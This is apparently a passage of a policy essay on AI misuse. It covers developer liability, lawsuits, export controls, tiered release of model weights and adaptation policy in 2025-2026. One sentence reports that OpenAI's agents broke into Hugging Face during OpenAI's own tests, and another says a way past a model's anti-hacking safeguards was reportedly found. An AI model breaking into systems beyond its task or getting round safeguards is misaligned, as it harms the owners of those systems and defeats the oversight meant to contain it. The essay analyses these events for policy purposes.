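A developer that keeps its model on its own servers and monitors its use probably doesn't become an accomplice by selling access to the public. A negligence claim would depend on what its staff saw or should have seen. Hospitals attacked by a criminal using the model would have a good case if the filters had flagged the criminal for weeks and nobody closed the account. Their case would be weaker if the criminal had split the attack into innocent-looking jobs. A court that considered only what the developer actually knew would reward companies for not looking. It could avoid this by asking what a careful developer would have noticed.

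Another developer tries to make its model dangerous before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and finds that the model adds little to what people can already download. That is good evidence of reasonable care. The hospitals would also struggle to prove that the attack wouldn't have happened without the release, since the criminal could have used a similar model. *Causation in the Law* discusses the same difficulty with a person who sells a gun to a killer who could easily have got another. One answer is to define the outcome more precisely, as a killing with that particular gun. A court that reasoned this way might count the release as a cause of the attack, but the developer would still have been careful.

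The hospitals' best case is against a developer that publishes weights even though its own tests show the model can break into well-defended systems. The release was careless because such an attack was likely, so under the Restatement rule the criminal's choice wouldn't excuse the developer. Giving everyone the same file still wouldn't by itself make the developer an accomplice.

Liability also depends on the kind of harm. A 2005 version of Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a rule that factory owners must fence off machinery to stop workers from touching it. A worker harmed by the machine's noise can't base a claim on the missing fence, even if a fence would have muffled the noise. Similarly, a developer that ignored evidence of hacking ability might be liable for the hospital attack but not for a poisoning that its tests gave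 no reason to expect.

Z.ai falls between the last two developers, because it tested GLM-5.3 and warned the public before it published the weights. A court would have to weigh the model's benefit to small security teams against the risk. The case might never reach that question, because the hospitals might be unable to prove which model the criminal used.

### Lawsuits and laws in 2025 and 2026

The cases that have reached court mostly concern shootings, suicides and fake images. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful deaths (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty were new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting but hadn't alerted the police, so the dispute is partly about how a developer should respond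 to what its monitoring finds.

Other suits concern the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In September 2026 OpenAI replied to one suit that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow argues that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI from her claims (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On 25 November OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

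OpenAI's point about factual information is reasonable for facts anyone can look up, but weaker if a chatbot adapted its advice to a particular plan or encouraged the user. In May 2025, another federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. That case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was against a different company and concerned a teenager's suicide. It was one trial judge's early ruling, and it didn't involve a crime by a user.

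Two other cases come closer to misuse by a third party. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman is suing xAI because its chatbot made sexually explicit images of her. She sued only the chatbot's maker, although users had supplied the prompts (Stone 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*). In the second case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself is suing OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed that suit to continue alongside a separate one for the mother's estate, but the ruling concerned only whether both could proceed at once (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

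Legislators have begun to change the rules. In 2025 California passed AB 316, which stops companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that a user's crime was unforeseeable or broke the causal link. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product remains fully liable even if someone else's act contributed to the damage.

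Proposals in the US Congress go further. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, reported on 1 October 2026, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Negligence is mostly state law in the United States, so the wording of that override could decide whether victims gain or lose.

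### Liability without carelessness

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks negligence is too weak for the most dangerous AI systems. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a court can't easily say which precautions a careful company would have taken. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for all the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. This gives developers a reason to look for better precautions, and to delay a release when they can't find any.

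American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, occasionally even when a criminal causes the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves deliberately blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage. The Alaska Supreme Court held those responsible for storing the explosives liable for the damage, however careful they had been. But an explosives store stays in one place under its owner's control, unlike published model weights.

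A catastrophe could also cost far more than any developer could pay. Suppose a company worth $5 billion creates a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, and that legislatures require insurance. If the same company also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident, punitive damages of $950 million for that accident would add the missing $95 million to its expected loss.

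In this example the punitive damages are 19 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, so courts might not allow one this large. The method is also harder to apply to misuse than to accidents. A near-disaster in a company's own tests may be good evidence of the risk of a worse one, but a small fraud tells us little about whether a different person will attempt mass murder.

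The other main objection to strict liability concerns open research. A university that publishes model weights earns little from them, while most of the benefit goes to other people, but strict liability would make it pay for the harm. An insurer also couldn't monitor what users did with the model. Governments could subsidise valuable research, or exempt work done outside commerce, as the European directive does for some free and open-source software, but an exemption wouldn't make a dangerous model safer. Limiting strict liability to models with a demonstrated dangerous capability would spare most researchers, but it would give developers a reason not to test for such capabilities.

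### Blame and prevention

In his encyclopedia entry, Honoré points out that the law often places a risk on someone who didn't cause the harm. An employer, for example, pays for wrongs that employees commit at work. Strict liability can likewise make a blameless company pay, though this may seem unfair. Honoré also mentions a proposal by the judge and scholar Richard Posner to place responsibility on whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply.

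The party that can reduce a risk at the lowest cost may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the risk to the hospitals would fall by half if the police spent $50 million on finding criminals, if the hospitals spent $20 million on updating their software, or if the developer spent $2 million on delaying publication and warning the hospitals. The criminal deserves the blame, but the developer should act first, even if it has been careful throughout.

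Once the weights are public, though, the cheapest remaining protection may be for hospitals to update their software. When GLM-5.3 found a way into Firefox, Mozilla had to repair the browser, although it had no part in building or releasing the model. A court or legislature could still require a careless model publisher to pay for repairs that only hospitals and software companies can make.

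## Which controls each view supports

A developer that expects to pay for harm may take more care, but governments can also act before anyone gets hurt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. In the hospital example, the initial harm is the break-in, and the impact is what happens to patients while the computers are down.

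The main policies try to prevent different steps, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Policy | Step it tries to prevent | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Development by more groups | Dangerous models need many advanced chips, and governments can trace them |
| Security for model weights | Diffusion through theft | Nobody publishes an equivalent model |
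| Screening of customers | Diffusion to attackers | Attackers can't switch to an unscreened model |
| Tiered release | Diffusion through publication | Tests find the danger in time, and every capable developer follows the rules |
| Pursuit of attackers | Harmful use | Police can find attackers, or fear of arrest deters them |
| Defence | Initial harm | A defence exists, and people install it before the attack |
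| Remedy | Wider impact | People can contain or repair the damage |

If ordinary commerce spreads dangerous capabilities, a government can regulate the commerce or prepare for its results, so the diffusion claim doesn't favour either half of this table. The necessity claim gives a government reason both to pursue attackers and to keep the capability away from them.

It matters more whether catastrophe can happen without anyone choosing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own tests, where there was no customer to screen or criminal to arrest. But a hospital's backup system helps whether or not anyone meant to shut down the main one.

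### Chips, weights and customers

The best-known plan for nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It borrows three controls from policy on weapons of mass destruction. Governments restrict uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and could also track advanced AI chips by monitoring shipments and having chips report their location. They guard secret weapon designs, and could help companies guard model weights. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make known pathogens, and AI companies could likewise detect and block malicious requests.

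Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. For the great powers, they rely on deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. They admit that the technical parts of their plan are easier than the political ones. Engineers can add a location feature to a chip, but officials then have to catch smugglers and persuade other countries to cooperate.

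Chips are most like uranium while a capability is new and only a large cluster can produce it. Controls on chips become less effective as training gets cheaper. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still built competitive models, partly through more efficient methods. Smuggling also weakens the controls. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips.

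Chip controls can still help despite these failures. A control that slows Chinese developers by a few months also delays everyone waiting to download their models, including terrorists who could never have trained one. But this works only if the control slows every developer that would publish the capability, and it does little about a model that is already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

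Guarding weights also becomes less valuable over time. A thief who took Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had its hacking skills almost five months before GLM-5.3 became available. The same theft in September would have helped him much less, at least for writing single exploits. Customer screening has a similar weakness, because although a DNA company can inspect each order, nobody inspects the requests a person makes to a model on his own computer.

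### Export controls after publication

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required export licences for some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing the rule.

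On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The department reportedly feared that someone had found a way past the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

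This appears to be the first American export control to take a working model away from its users. A Lawfare article calls it the first on any model and says earlier controls covered only chips, but the 2025 rule had already covered models on paper. The day after the letter, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Z.ai must have planned the release earlier, because no company trains a model overnight, although the article calls it the market's reply. Still, a foreign company that had just lost access to Fable 5 could download a fairly capable substitute that no American official could switch off.

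The June letter worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the chips, the unpublished weights and access to the developer's servers, which all come before publication.

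A government could also require a licence to publish model weights. Just Security objects that developers would then have to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Such a rule might also conflict with the right to free speech in the United States. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include protections for speech either way.

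### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes something between a ban and unrestricted publication. A developer would test a model against specific threats and open it only as far as the results justified. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could share the weights with researchers after checking their credentials, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with patient data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where they can use it without holding a copy. Some future models might be too dangerous to open at any level.

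The sandbox is the safer of the two intermediate tiers, because a developer can close it. A vetted researcher who holds the weights can leak them, as somebody did with LLaMA in 2023. Licence terms offer little extra protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for military purposes.

The tests also have to cover what a model can do after someone retrains it, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. The think tank cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it, and that standard tests often miss the change. This gives people who doubt the necessity claim their own reason to support tiered release.

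But tiers work only if they bind everyone who can build the model. The think tank points out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. A rule that applied only to American or European companies would have left Z.ai free to publish GLM-5.3.

### Pursuing attackers

People who put most weight on the attacker's choice want the police to do more. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump took a step in this direction by telling the Attorney General to prioritise existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

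This approach doesn't restrict honest users, and it can work before or after an attack. Aum Shinrikyo dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 because it feared a raid. But deterrence requires someone who fears prison and a police force that can reach them. Many ransomware gangs operate from countries that won't extradite them, and a person who expects to die in an attack has little to fear from a court. If an attacker uses an open-weight model, the police also won't have a developer's records.

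Prosecution is therefore best suited to crimes that many people commit repeatedly for money, because police can learn from earlier cases and every arrest prevents some later crimes. Prosecution is least suited to a single attack that kills millions, since no punishment afterwards would make up for failing to prevent it. Detecting preparations for such an attack matters far more than the length of the prison sentence.

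### Avoiding, defending and remedying

All the policies discussed so far, except pursuing attackers, are meant to change what AI systems can do or who has them. Adaptation takes both as given. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to the difference between cutting emissions and building sea walls in climate policy.

Adaptation comes in three kinds, which the paper illustrates with the example of a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets.

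*Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company could hide its employees' contact details, and the state could make punishment more likely, so pursuing attackers also counts as adaptation. *Defence* is meant to make the emails fail once the criminal has sent them. The company could train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people see its most sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the harm once the criminal gets in. If the company makes weapons, it could keep false documents on its servers so that a foreign buyer couldn't trust the stolen ones.

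For the hospitals, avoidance might mean agreements between countries to prosecute hackers, defence would mean updated software, and remedy would mean backup systems and plans for rapid repair. Each protects them if the one before it fails. Bernardi and colleagues offer such measures to help people think of options, and don't claim to have shown that any particular one works.

They want more adaptation for two main reasons. The first is that restrictions get harder to maintain as more developers become able to train capable models. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 by 2024. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will apply to more and more people, perhaps eventually including private citizens. Covering only the most capable models of the moment could stay manageable, but each capability would fall outside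 the rule as the frontier advanced, so somebody would have to prepare for its wider use. The second reason is that restrictions also block good uses. Keeping virology out of a model's training, for example, prevents it from helping students and vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing before a harm occurs so that it does less damage. They think nonproliferation can make society less resilient. If a policy depends on keeping a capability from every attacker, one leak or one uncooperative country can defeat it, and people who trusted the policy may have built no other defenses. Restrictions also tend to leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a flaw in one company's model affects a large part of the economy. Many resilience measures, such as better email filters, would be worth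 having even if AI progress slowed.

This argument is persuasive where the harm comes from many separate attacks and defenders can improve after each one, but less so where the first successful attempt could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for a whole industry to adopt a new tool, and GLM-5.3 reached attackers within months of Mythos Preview.

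### Nine months of work and a four-month lag

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She considers using this time to prepare more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the capability from spreading. For open-weight models, the buffer is about as long as the lag.

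Suppose that defences against a new capability take nine months to deploy and that the lag is four months. If defenders start work when the capability first appears, attackers can download it five months before the work is finished, so society is exposed for five months. A three-month delay in the open release cuts the exposure to two months. If *D* is the time the defence takes, *L* the lag and *d* the delay, all in months, the exposure lasts:

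D − L − d

If the result is zero or less, the defence is ready in time. Finishing the defence three months sooner would help as much as delaying the release by three months, and it wouldn't need agreement from foreign developers, whereas a delay has to bind all of them. If one developer waits three months but a rival publishes an equivalent model one month after the original date, the exposure falls only from five months to four.

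The delay is useful because defenders are working during it. The table below shows what happens if they aren't, assuming a 2% chance of a successful major attack in each month of exposure.

| Situation | Exposure without delay | Exposure with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the defence starts when the capability first appears | 5 months (9.6% chance of an attack) | 2 months (4.0%) |
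| Work starts only when the weights become public | 9 months (16.6%) | 9 months (16.6%) |
| No defence is possible; total over the first five years | 56 months (68%) | 53 months (66%) |

In the second case, the delay postpones nine dangerous months without removing any of them. In the third, attackers still have the capability for almost the whole five years. Even then, a delay has some value, because it gives people three more safe months and a little time to look for a defence that nobody has thought of. But a government that had relied on it for protection would get far less than it expected.

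The 2% is invented, and the calculation treats a defence as useless until it is finished and perfect afterwards. In practice, protection builds up gradually, and some owners never update their equipment. The calculation also leaves out attackers who misuse closed models or steal weights before the open release. Even so, it suggests that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which gave defenders nearly five months, did more good than Z.ai's two-week pause.

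### Concentrated power and missing defences

The June letter to Anthropic illustrates what critics of nonproliferation fear. One department switched off two leading models for most of the world without publishing its order. At that month's G7 meeting, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that cutting off access in this way would damage the economies that build on American AI as well as the companies that sell it. Even a government that uses this power carefully will decide which hospitals, banks and foreign allies get the best tools. Companies that hold the controlled models also gain customers who have no alternative supplier.

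Restrictions can also slow defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping both open and closed models available so that defensive tools can spread widely. A small security team that can't get Mythos can still use GLM-5.3. But how much software a restriction leaves unrepaired depends on who has access. Giving the model first to the maintainers of the most important programs can protect millions of people who never use the model themselves. The objection to restrictions is strongest for organisations with unusual systems of their own, which Anthropic's chosen partners are unlikely to inspect.

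Adaptation, by contrast, can fail even when everyone has full access to the best models, because it needs a defence that people can afford and install faster than attackers can get around it. Such a defence is often possible against hacking, since one repair can protect every copy of a program and costs almost nothing to distribute. The main exception is old equipment that nobody updates.

Biological threats may be much harder to defend against, because a vaccine takes far longer to deliver than a software fix. If the defence took 24 months and the lag were four months, the exposure would last 20 months, and a three-month delay would remove only 15% of it. General measures could shorten *D*, because governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation before they know which disease is coming. Nobody knows how well these measures would work against a disease designed to spread.

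For this reason, adaptation in biology probably has to concentrate on avoidance. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tighter controls on laboratory equipment, ingredients and sensitive biological databases. These are in effect nonproliferation measures, applied to materials and data instead of AI models. They work only if an attacker still needs something that a supplier can refuse to sell. If that stopped being true, keeping the most dangerous biological capabilities out of published models would be one of the few options left, whatever the effect on competition.

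So the choice between the two approaches should depend on the capability. If people can build a defence, restrictions are justified mainly because they give people time to build it, and they should end once it is in place. When nobody knows of a defence, restrictions have to last much longer, which makes them much more burdensome and a leak much more likely.

### American policy on open-weight models

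The June executive order asked federal agencies to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine frontier models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House told leading American companies that government testing under the framework wouldn't cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

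The report relies on unnamed people who knew about a private meeting. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* adds that the White House had no immediate comment. Other outlets described the exemption differently: *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it covered open models in general, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua described an exemption for American ones. All three accounts could be true if the framework exempts every open-weight model. Xinhua also reported that exempt models might face review later if they became much more capable, and that the White House didn't intend to publish the framework.

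The published order can't confirm the exemption, but it does show that the scheme was voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes the order as saying that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". American developers therefore had no duty to submit their models under the order either, so the August decision to leave out Chinese open-weight models was a smaller concession than some headlines implied. The order's wording also didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later.

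The government tested GLM-5.3 anyway, since CAISI could download it like anyone else. But it published its assessment almost three weeks after the weights became public. By then, a bad result could warn defenders but not stop the release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that any government programme to reduce AI risks should include them, because the risks are foreseeable whether or not a developer publishes the weights.

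The administration has moved in the other direction. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The statement is official, unlike the August leaks, but it doesn't mention testing.

Officials worry more about dependence on China. In mid-November they were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They had not restricted the models or punished their developers. A congressional report released later that month found that American businesses widely used Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report's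 account of the security risks vague but praises its proposal to support American alternatives.

That proposal might reduce China's influence, but a criminal could misuse an American open-weight model just as easily. Disclosure would embarrass an airline or a bank but have no effect on a ransomware gang. Neither policy blocks any of the steps between the spread of a dangerous capability and its misuse.

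The parts of the June order that address misuse are mostly adaptation measures. The order gives priority to defending federal and military computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also sets up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity and gives state and local authorities more access to defensive AI tools. American policy in late 2026 is therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice than to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's, except for the chip controls and the restrictions on Mythos 5.

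### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and stop "non-state actors or malicious entities" from getting tools to attack important computer systems. This is the usual argument for nonproliferation, and it comes from the government of a country whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

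The draft would ban the export of AI systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code. It would also require a licence for frontier models. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, says these would include any model that has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10^26 operations, or is in the top ten of a recognised ranking. The size thresholds will cover more models every year, since Alibaba already plans some with five to ten trillion parameters. The ranking threshold rises as the best models improve, so it is closer to the kind of rule Bernardi and colleagues think could stay manageable.

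The American letter of June cut off access to models on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese proposal, by contrast, would not cover certain AI services offered through APIs and websites, Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The proposal concentrates on the transfer of weights and other core technology, the form of diffusion that nobody can reverse.

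The draft may still change little. It excludes technology that is already public, which would include GLM-5.3, and exports involving open-source development could receive automatic licences. Colville thinks the main question is whether these licences will be just paperwork or a real means of control. An interim rule already requires companies to register covered exports. Registration will also give officials better information for their final decision, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Public consultation ran until 15 November.

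If Chinese officials took three months to review each frontier model before allowing its publication, attackers everywhere would wait longer to get it. Defenders would benefit from the delay only if somebody told them what the model could do.
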